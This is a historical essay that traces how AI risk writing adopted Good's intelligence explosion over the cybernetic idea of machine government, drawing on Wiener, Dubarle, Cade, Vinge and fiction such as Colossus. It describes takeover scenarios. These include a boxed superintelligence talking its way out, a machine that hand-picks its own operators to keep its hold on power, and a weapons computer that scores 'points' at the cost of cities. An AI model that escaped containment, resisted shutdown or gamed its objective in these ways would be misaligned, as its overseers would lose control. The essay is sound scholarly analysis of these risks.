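# Why writers on AI risk kept the intelligence explosion and dropped machine government

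## Two ideas of how machines could come to rule

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, scientists and novelists described two ways machines might come to rule people. In the first, someone builds a machine that can design a better machine, which designs a better one still, until humans no longer decide what happens. The second does not require machines smarter than people. People hand economic planning, the command of missiles, or the running of daily life to machines that do the job well enough, and later find that they cannot take it back.

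The runaway process of design is usually called the intelligence explosion. The handing over has no standard name, so "machine government" here means the running of a state or an economy by machines to which people have given the task. Since the late 1990s, writers on AI risk have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity or permanently disempower it, and they have usually explained how this would happen through an intelligence explosion. Machine government seems to have dropped out of their work, though only reading the texts can settle whether it did.

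### Good's explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. The argument first appears in Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture he gave at IBM. Most of the lecture is about neurons and about the perceptron, an early learning machine, and the explosion gets two paragraphs near the end. The better-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs in five steps:

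1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

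The third step is plausible for a single round. If human engineers managed to build this machine, then the machine, a far better engineer than any of them, ought to be able to build a better one. An explosion also requires, though Good did not say so, that each new machine be better than its maker at designing machines, and by margins that do not shrink. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, an endless series of them would add up to only twice the first.

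Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good granted that a human-level machine would be bad business, but thought it "fairly probable" that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent for double the money, though he offered no calculation. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

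Good's 1965 proviso about docility is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. In 1959 he had put the burden on the builders, saying that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings" and that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He still recognized the danger in 1965. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. Yet he opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

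The five steps don't specify how fast the explosion goes or how many machines take part. Although the word "explosion" suggests speed, the steps would hold just as well if each round of design took thirty years, or if machines in a thousand laboratories improved on one another's work. Good's reply to Bowden, that double the cost might buy ultraintelligence, is about money, not time.

Good did guess at the speed once, in 1959, but from a separate premise. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a certain "critical size". If so, the world would pass in "a very short transition period" from machines of little use to "a great many exceedingly good ones". The transition would be short because smaller brains are of little use, even if no machine ever designed another. The passage also describes a great many machines, whereas much later writing describes one.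 Good thought that people could alter the pace, and he wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, turned Good's argument into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

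Vinge called the event the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s about accelerating technology in general. Vinge told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he had first used it in his own sense on a conference panel in 1982. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was essential to the singularity, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches".

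Vinge argued for this unpredictability by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can work through "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster, and nothing in an animal's experience prepares it for what humans then do. Vinge thought that minds beyond ours would stand in the same relation to us. He meant minds that differed from ours in more than speed. He suspected that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would not reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog.

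Vinge also described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to their machines that they could fairly be called superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought merging people with computers was probably an easier route than pure AI. Some of these routes produce no separate machine that could rule, which later authors tend to leave out when they cite the essay for machine takeover.

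Good had hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but Vinge thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed keeping such machines behind physical barriers or under rules and using only their results. Vinge answered the first proposal by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Five minutes for the masters would be nine and a half years for the prisoner, who in that time would think of "helpful advice" that also opened the door. He thought rules would fail because any strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and people competing with one another would prefer the more dangerous model.

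Speed enters with Vinge too. He expected the change to come faster than any technical revolution so far, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. His support for this is the same analogy with the rise of humankind, which makes a fast change imaginable without supplying a rate. (He allowed that it might not come at all, for instance if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most researchers supposed.)

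### Steering by feedback

The idea of machine government grew out of another body of theory, cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, animals and societies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the English word in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman" and published the founding book, *Cybernetics*, the next year. In it he points out that "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. He meant the governor of a steam engine, but the word also has a political sense. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* records that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the French form, *cybernétique*, for the science of government.

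Feedback means that information about the result of an action returns to whatever controls the action. Wiener's everyday example is the thermostat. After someone sets it to 20 degrees, it measures the room's temperature and, without further human involvement, turns the heating up when the room is below 20 and down when it is above. Wiener called this negative feedback because the correction opposes what the system is already doing.

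A government can work in the same way as a thermostat. A ministry that wants to hold unemployment at four per cent counts the unemployed, compares the count with its target, and spends more or less to correct the difference. Much of administration can be described this way, though officials do it with forms and meetings. If a machine makes the comparison and issues the corrections, that is machine government on a small scale. The machine does not have to be intelligent, since a thermostat controls the temperature of a house without any intelligence.

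Political scientists and planners took up the idea in earnest. Apunen's *Semanttiset diagrammat ja Karl W. Deutschin yhteiskuntakybernetiikka* describes Karl Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) as an exploration of how far cybernetic theory could explain politics. According to Politika Peru's *The nerves of government*, Deutsch cared less about the muscles of the state than about its nerves. He treated governing as a problem of steering and communication more than of power. In the early 1970s, the British cybernetician Stafford Beer tried to regulate socialist Chile's economy through feedback. The Institute of Network Cultures notes that the project still had to run on telex machines.

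Wiener doubted that any of this would work well. Part of the problem is mathematical. A badly designed thermostat makes the temperature of a house swing wildly, and delay makes the swings worse. Wiener showed that when the only thing in the loop is a delay, the correction must stay below a strength of 1 in his units. At a strength of 1.2, an error of 10 in one direction becomes 12 in the other, then 14.4 in the first, and so on without limit. A ministry working from last quarter's figures has this kind of delay.

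Wiener's larger doubt was about people. He thought society had remarkably few processes that keep it stable. Free markets did not provide them, because players in a game with many sides form coalitions and then betray their partners. Newspapers and radio might have done so, but they belonged to the people most interested in money and power. Some of his friends hoped that cybernetics would let society control itself as physics had let it control matter, and he told them they were too optimistic. Even if people agreed to restrain ruthless power, somebody would have to do it, and he saw nothing to stop that power from returning to the hands "of those most avid for it". In his introduction to a 1989 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Steve Heims quotes Wiener's 1947 view that there was "a very slight hope" that the good done by the new science would outweigh its contribution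 to the concentration of power. These doubts are a reason to expect machine government to turn out badly, but not much reason to expect that nobody will try it. By the end of 1948, a French reviewer of *Cybernetics* was already imagining a machine to govern whole nations.

### Who acts, and how power passes

In Good's account, people act only once, when they build the first machine. After that the machines do the work, and nobody has to hand over power, because it goes to whoever is best at getting things done, and the machines are now better at that than people. The explosion cannot happen without superhuman intelligence.

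Machine government comes about through a series of human choices. A minister adopts a planning system, for example, and then a general adopts a warning system because the other side has one. Each choice is a delegation, a deliberate transfer of decisions from people to machines, usually for gain or under competitive pressure. Each delegation may be sensible on its own and can in principle be reversed. Together they become hard to reverse because of dependence, the condition in which people can no longer do without the machines, whether or not anyone decided to hand over power. Someone may still control the machines at the end of this process, in which case rule by machine is also rule by whoever owns the machine.

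The two ideas were connected, partly through a common ancestry. An online post, *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion of 1959*, reproduces a text by Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in Wiener's circle, about a machine that copies itself, learns, and so "could make other machines better adapted to its environment". The passage lacks only the idea that the new machines would also be better designers. In cybernetic terms, the explosion is also a loop, but one with positive feedback, where each result strengthens the process that produced it. Heims remarks that Wiener tended to regard positive feedback as merely destructive.

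Writers on the intelligence explosion also borrowed from the idea of machine government. In Good's 1959 version, people delegate all the problems of science and technology to the machines once the explosion begins. Vinge argued that laws against thinking machines would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage too great to forgo, the same pressure that drives machine government. Before returning to superhuman minds, he remarked in a parenthesis that software for running group decisions, if applied to politics, would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

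Two later writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, did the most to make the explosion the standard account. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to general readers. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. For most of the time since, he has argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would kill everyone unless its makers first solved a very hard problem.

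Why did these two, and the people who wrote around them, build on Good and Vinge rather than on the literature of machine government? Perhaps the explosion was the stronger argument, and careful people kept it for that reason. Perhaps they worked with what they had read, which included Vinge. Politics may have been the reason, since several early authors belonged to the Extropians, a libertarian circle devoted to transcending human limits through technology, and a story about planners handing the state to a computer could have looked to them like an old quarrel about socialism. Or the question may be mistaken, because AI risk writing absorbed machine government under other names. That last possibility needs checking against the texts early, since the more machine government they contain, the less the other three answers have to explain.

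## Planning, military command and dependence

In the older accounts, machines gain power in different ways, by planning an economy, commanding missiles or looking after people at home. A later author could easily borrow one of these accounts without the others.

### Planning

Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, theologian and logician, imagined a machine for governing nations in his review of *Cybernetics*. *Le Monde* published the review on 28 December 1948, about ten weeks after the book came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that there were then hardly any computers in the world and none in France. Dubarle reasoned from simpler machines. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot under fire would probably be a moment later, and he thought a machine could play chess better than an average player. If one machine could forecast what a person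 would do and another could choose a good move, he saw no reason in principle why a larger one could not do both for a country.

In the French text that appears in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle describes a machine that would collect figures on production and the market. It would use these figures, the average psychology of the population, and the measures open to a government at that moment to calculate the most probable course of events. It could then work out, within limits, which decision was best. Dubarle could imagine such a machine covering every political decision, either in each of many states or in a single world government.

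Dubarle used game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do, to explain why this would give a government so much power. He thought of public life as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating all the parts. It could leave anyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without violence, just by playing well. A steelmaker who ignored the plan, for example, might find that the state had already steered his ore and customers to a rival.

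Dubarle doubted that the machine would come soon, mainly because its forecasts would not be stable. In politics the rules change during the game, partly because the players react to the results so far. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's re-election. Similarly, when people hear a forecast of a sugar shortage, they buy sugar and the shortage arrives early. Dubarle thought the system could be stable only if most people either were too unaware of what was going on to react or had enough goodwill to leave the decisions to a few privileged leaders. He called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics but gave no mathematical argument for it.

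Herbert Simon, the American social scientist, offered another way out in 1954. He showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it, provided that the forecaster knows how they react and that the reaction has no sudden jumps. Suppose a candidate will get 60 per cent of the vote minus a fifth of the share the pollster announces, because some voters rally to the other side. If the pollster announces 50, the candidate gets 60 minus 10, which is 50. A planner could in principle do the same with sugar. But the planner has to know the reaction, and Dubarle's complaint was that reactions keep changing, so Simon's result reduces the obstacle but doesn't remove it.

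Wiener quoted Dubarle's article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared that one person or a group would use such machines to tighten their control over everyone else. He also thought leaders might govern without the machines, using techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had designed them. He was not frightened of what the machine might do by itself, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to have a thousandth part of a person's independent purpose.

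Wiener thought people had been safe so far because machines could not allow for the range of things people might do. A machine could therefore dominate only a society whose members had become nearly alike. This is close to Dubarle's condition that the mass of players be unaware. On both accounts, people have to become more predictable before a machine can govern them. Wiener also applied the word "machine" to bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". He thought anyone who put the wrong question to such a body would get the wrong answer, just as they would from a metal machine.

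Dubarle's phrase was still in use in 1980, when Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, applied it to the state's automated files in an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. The average French citizen then had an entry in two hundred files. Kalfon thought that machines for governing made the people who held them more effective but no wiser, and that officials could hide behind them.

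Isaac Asimov imagined planning machines that nobody abuses. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the economy, and people carry out the plans. War and unemployment have ended. Then the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, notices small faults, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the Machines' instructions, and he wants to ban the society.

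The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines already know about the disobedience and allow for it in their next calculation. Their builders made them unable to let humanity come to harm. They have worked out that humanity would suffer without them, so they are arranging minor failures to remove their opponents from their positions. Byerley protests that humankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand.

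Nine years before Good's lecture, Asimov gave the Machines an origin that resembles the intelligence explosion. Mathematicians spent years designing a brain that could help with the calculations, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued through ten such steps. These steps did not set off runaway growth in intelligence. The Machines rule because people gave them the economy to run and the results were too good to give up.

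Stories like this cannot show that the events they describe would happen. The mathematician Marcia Ascher, who surveyed the genre, valued it for its concern with the social and moral side of new technology (*Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, 1962). Outside fiction, two governments did try to plan with computers.

Chile's attempt was Cybersyn, which Stafford Beer began in 1971 for Salvador Allende's government. Nationalised factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer program checked them for changes too large to be chance. The system was to warn the factory's own manager first, and higher levels only if the trouble continued. Beer's team also built an operations room with seven chairs and a set of screens, where officials would make the decisions themselves. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, ministers used the telex network to direct the lorries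 that were still running. The rest of the system was only partly working when the armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, and the new regime abandoned it.

The Soviet plan, OGAS, was far larger. From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to manage the whole economy, with a main centre in Moscow, up to two hundred regional centres and about twenty thousand terminals in factories and offices. The finance minister opposed the plan in the Politburo in 1970, partly because it would have strengthened a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo backed only a reduced version. Ministries kept building their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. Benjamin Peters recounts this history in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

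Soldiers stopped Cybersyn, and officials who stood to lose influence denied OGAS the resources it needed. Neither project ended because a machine had grown too powerful. The Soviet case is evidence against assuming that people will readily delegate, since ministries preferred to keep their own figures even though Glushkov promised better results. It is fairly weak evidence, because the computers of 1970 could not do much of what he promised, and ministries lost little by refusing them. A ministry that saw a rival gain an advantage by delegating would have had a harder choice.

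### Military command

Armed states face that choice more sharply than ministries do. By 1954 Wiener thought that a kind of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. He meant groups of strategists in Washington, and probably in Moscow, rather than a single computer that made policy. These strategists applied game theory so mechanically that they behaved like parts of a machine.

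Missiles then left much less time to think. Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles the president had a few minutes, and nobody could call a missile back. Many people feared that a small fault in the machinery would start a war. In Pomona, California, where nearby test launches had made automatic garage doors fly open, residents worried that opening a garage door might launch a missile.

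Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made a general argument out of this loss of time. He no longer called machines crude. Programs that learned to play checkers could now beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of practice. He was careful to say that his argument did not depend on machines being more intelligent than people, and it goes roughly like this:

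1. To prevent a disaster, people must be able to stop the machine, and they must also know in time that it needs stopping.
2. A machine may act much faster than people can follow, so they may come to understand what it did only after it has finished.
3. People who could have stopped it may therefore fail to, for lack of information.

Wiener compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals from his legs about their position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible. The owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

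Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and would therefore learn whatever the scoring rewarded. Suppose a game awards ten points for each enemy missile base destroyed and takes away one for each home city lost. A machine that plays it well will give up nine cities for one base. Wiener feared exactly this, "a nominal victory on points" that costs the country its survival. (A related passage in the article, on making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really want, later became its most famous.)

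Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (as quoted by Pessimists Archive). In a longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he explains that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

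Samuel's reply works against anyone who thinks machines will come to want power, but Wiener's war machine has no wants. It gives up cities because its programmers told it to score points and wrote the rules for pursuing them, so giving up cities is a "subsidiary intention" in Samuel's sense. A machine without a will can also still be too fast for its operators to follow. Good (1962) thought the old saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do was becoming less convincing now that programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems.

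Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades later. In comments on an early paper by Wiener, he called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had largely not justified them. He did now expect computers to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. He also objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Their views on this point were closer than they sounded, since Wiener had written in 1954 that the danger came from what people make of the machine.

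Wiener explained why commanders could not supervise a fast machine, but said less about why they would install one. C. Maxwell Cade gave a reason in 1966, in a passage reproduced in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk. Cade assumed that a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a great national effort to build, and that the nation that built it would want its advice on major decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make the advice worse, but without restrictions the machine would in effect run the country. Yet any major nation under such an intelligence would "quickly rise to a position of world domination", so each nation would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or fall under the power of nations that already had.

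Cade's dilemma has the form of a two-player game. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. Each cell lists Nation A's result first.

| | B restricts its machine | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts its machine** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restricts its machine, A gets 3 by restricting its own and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by restricting and 2 by delegating. Whatever B does, A gets one point more by delegating, and the same is true for B. So even leaders who are neither foolish nor hungry for power will both delegate and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had restricted their machines.

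Nations deal with each other year after year, however, and this can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each nation restricts its machine for as long as the other does, and delegates for ever once the other has delegated. A nation that delegates first gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If it values each year's result at a fraction *d* of the year before, restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and delegating first is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is a half or more, so leaders who care reasonably about the future could keep restricting their machines, as long as each could see what the other was doing.

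But the threat works only if the nation left behind has a next year in which to carry it out. Cade's word "quickly" rules this out, because a nation that rises at once to world domination keeps its 4 for good and can't be punished later. His trap therefore depends on speed much more than it first appears to.

The argument also depends on the assumption that delegating alone is worth 4. By Cade's own account, the nation that does so has surrendered its government to a machine. If leaders saw this as a loss and rated it at 2.5, neither side would gain by moving first, and mutual restraint would be stable even in a single round. The pressure to delegate is irresistible only for leaders who believe the machine will keep serving them, which Cade had just given them reason to doubt.

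Cade expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth, because the last two mechanical ministers would have to combine or one would have to defeat the other. In *Colossus*, a novel that D. F. Jones published the same year, they combine. An American president gives a computer sole control of the country's nuclear missiles, expecting it to be faster and calmer than any human commander. Its builders seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. The two ask for a communications link, begin with elementary arithmetic, and within hours are doing mathematics that no one can follow. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles. The governments restore it, and the joined machines rule the world by threatening to launch more.

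In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser describes this as an arms race in which one computer "self-improves enough to take control of the planet". Hong, summarising the 1970 film, likewise says the computer rapidly becomes intelligent and gets out of control. Colossus does grow more intelligent, but it could destroy cities from its first day in service because a president had given it the missiles and made sure nobody could take them back.

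### Dependence

The handover to Colossus takes place on a particular day, with someone's signature. The English novelist Samuel Butler thought that power could pass to machines gradually, without a formal handover. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he warned that people were daily giving machines more power to regulate themselves and would in time become the inferior race. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that any claim that this was impossible would prove that human servitude had already begun.

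Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a professor argues that machines are evolving. They cannot breed by themselves, but neither can red clover, which needs bees. People breed machines by discarding poor designs and improving good ones, and anyone who refuses to use the best machines loses to competitors who do. In the professor's words, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He says people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more.

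The machines in Butler's argument need no intelligence, since people act for them. Wiener admired the warning but told his readers not to take it too seriously, because Butler could not have understood how automatic machines behave and was writing figuratively. Butler did allow that people could reverse the process. In *Erewhon*, people destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a civil war that kills half the population.

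In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells and depend on a worldwide Machine for food, air, music and one another's company on screens. They became dependent without being conquered. Each generation served the Machine more efficiently and understood it less, until no one alive understood it as a whole. When the music develops a strange gasping noise, people complain to a committee but eventually get used to it, as they do to mouldy fruit and foul bath water. By the time the committee admits that the apparatus for making repairs needs repair itself, it is too late to save the Machine, which soon stops, and almost everyone dies.

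In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), people suffer because robots faithfully follow their directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots arrive in a small town on a free trial, and households accept them because they cook, clean and build better than anyone else. To guard people from harm, the robots take away cars, sharp tools and dangerous hobbies, then almost everything else that people did for themselves. When someone is unhappy, the robots operate on the person's brain. The inventor had wanted to end war, so he built the central brain that controls the robots to be safe from human tampering, and now he cannot change the directive.

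Wiener returned to dependence late in life. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger that computers would get the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness". In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, he warned that the future would not be a "comfortable hammock" in which people could lie while "robot slaves" waited on them (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). He thought machines would make greater demands on human intelligence, and that people who expected otherwise would stop paying attention.

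Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide readership in April 2000 with his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The article reprinted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy had some sympathy for its reasoning before he learned that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose home-made bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy condemned Kaczynski but still thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

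Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered what would happen if people let them make all the decisions. He expected people to accept more and more of the machines' decisions because the results were better, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control instead, he thought, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need everyone else's work. Wiener, whose politics were very different, had earlier had the same fear about who would control the machines.

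Kaczynski's argument, though, does not show why needing a machine would mean obeying it. A large city would soon be in desperate trouble without electricity, yet nobody thinks that the power grid governs the city. Engineers understand the grid, other people decide what it is for, and both groups could change it without cutting off the electricity. Dependence becomes rule only if the machines also make choices that people disagree about, and nobody can check those choices or replace the machines with others. Butler's argument alone establishes only dependence. Forster supplied part of what was missing by imagining that no one understood the whole Machine, and Williamson supplied the rest with a directive that no one could change.

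Good also described people becoming dependent on a machine, but he started from an ultraintelligent one. By 1970 he was considering the suggestion that people keep a hand on such a machine's power switch, in a passage that also appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He thought the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and could later replace them with robots. Although the machine is far more intelligent than its operators, it keeps its power because people have become used to taking its advice.

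The older accounts overlap with his in places like this one, but they make different assumptions about how machines come to rule:

| | Planning | Military command | Dependence | Good's intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Years, as a government extends the plan | Slow to install, then minutes in a crisis | Usually generations; much faster in Williamson | Not fixed by the argument; Good guessed that it would be short |
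| **Number of machines** | One for each state or region, or one for the world | One for each rival power, which may combine | Countless machines in Butler, one vast system in Forster | One to begin with; "a great many" in the 1959 version |
| **Intelligence needed** | Good forecasting; Asimov's Machines also outthink their critics | Only speed for Wiener; superhuman ability for Cade | None in Butler or Forster; better than human in Kaczynski | Beyond any human in every intellectual activity |
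| **Who consents** | The government; everyone else cooperates or faces ruin | A few leaders, under pressure from rivals | Nearly everyone, in small steps | Whoever builds the first machine |
| **Can people undo it?** | Yes, while officials can still plan without the machine | Yes, until someone seals the system, but a nation that withdraws alone risks domination | Only at a terrible cost, and in Forster and Williamson not at all | Only if the machine is docile |

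## What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and later writers cited and what they left out

Bostrom cites Wiener in *Superintelligence* only in an endnote, as an exception to his remark that the pioneers of AI mostly ignored the risks of their work. He quotes the famous sentence from Wiener's 1960 article on automation about making sure that a machine's purpose is the one people really want. The note does not mention the war machine in the same article or Dubarle's machine for governing nations.

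Bostrom knew Wiener's article and took from it the one idea he needed, so AI risk writers did not simply forget Wiener. Later writers treated several older works, including some by Good, in much the same way.

### The main texts

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a nearly book-length work on how to build a machine whose actions would benefit people. Two of his examples of obviously unfriendly AI come from films: the agents in *The Matrix* and Skynet in *Terminator 2*. He brings up Asimov's laws of robotics because many people instinctively like the idea that no AI should ever be allowed to kill a human.

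Yudkowsky noted that much fiction and speculation about AI concerns a clash with humans. Some authors see AIs as enemies, some as allies and some as comrades, and he traced all these stories to evolved human social instincts. A machine administrator doesn't fit this scheme very well. Asimov's planning Machines and Forster's worldwide Machine have a job to do, and the trouble comes from how much people rely on them.

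The book does include a small governing machine. Yudkowsky contrasts a futurist who imagines a human-level AI running a city's traffic with one who imagines a superintelligence running all the matter in a solar system. He then invents a planet where people fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a perfectly friendly traffic controller would direct cars to the side that actually is. Yudkowsky admits that the inhabitants would call this a moral question, but he thinks outsiders would see that it is a factual one.

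Wiener would have asked who put the controller in charge of the roads, and what the legislature could do if it disagreed with the result. These questions hardly arise in Yudkowsky's example, because he stipulates that everybody wants the same thing and that the machine is perfect. That is reasonable for defining good behaviour in a machine, which was his aim, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a city should let a machine control its traffic.

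Yudkowsky also adopted the rule that no safety measure may depend on the AI having limited intelligence, because AIs may improve far beyond the human level, and very quickly, so any such measure would fail in the long run. This rule sets aside most of the older machines, since it makes a planner no cleverer than Dubarle's only an early stage of the problem. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", has a similar effect. Forster's Machine and Wiener's war computer do not meet it, so an author writing about superintelligence does not need to explain leaving them out.

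The year before, Bostrom had proposed a list of questions for a philosophy of superintelligence. He asked whether builders could make such a mind good in advance, whether it could outwit people who had taken precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. He also asked how people would see themselves once they had to "abdicate the throne of wisdom". He did not ask who would own the machine or what office it would hold.

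Some of the neglect extended beyond machine government to earlier work on the intelligence explosion. In January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on his topic. Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, complained that *Creating Friendly AI* cited hardly any of the relevant literature, and he listed more than thirty works that Yudkowsky could have used. They include Cade's argument about mechanical ministers, three papers by Good, and the 1952 McCulloch text that came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's own list omits Wiener. Since Yudkowsky passed over Good's papers as well as Cade's argument, his omissions don't clearly show that he chose one tradition over the other.

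Later that year Yudkowsky (2006) finished a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which came out in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Here he does cite Good for the explosion. He also quotes Vinge's remark about a dog's mind running at enormous speed to support his view that the gap between species is the nearest analogy for the gap between people and a superintelligence. He adds that the analogy doesn't help anyone who wants to make up detailed stories.

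In 2010 the Singularity Institute published an overview of its case that again cited Good and also cited Bill Joy. The institute described Joy as wanting to regulate and restrict dangerous technologies worldwide, and replied that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a treaty to do so hard to enforce. It did not answer the argument about dependence that Joy had reprinted from Kaczynski. Its point about competitive advantage resembles Cade's reason for expecting nations to hand control to machines.

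In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom wrote as a member of the movement and described Good and Vinge as contributors to the idea of a singularity. The table lists the references in these texts that are most directly relevant to the two ideas of machine rule.

| Work | On the intelligence explosion | On Wiener and stories of machine rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) | Fast self-improvement, as the background to the whole problem | Asimov's laws, for the appeal of a ban on killing; Skynet and *The Matrix*, as plainly unfriendly AI |
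| Bostrom, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) | Good and Vinge, for the history of the singularity | Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), for the word "robot" and a revolt by robot workers |
| Yudkowsky, draft chapter (2006) | Good, for the explosion; Vinge, for the gap between minds | *The Matrix*, for the habit of giving AI human emotions |
| Singularity Institute, overview (2010) | Good, for the explosion | Joy, for his proposal to restrict the technology |
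| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Good, for the explosion; Vinge, for the singularity | Wiener, as an early exception who saw a risk; Asimov's laws, as the usual example of control by rules |

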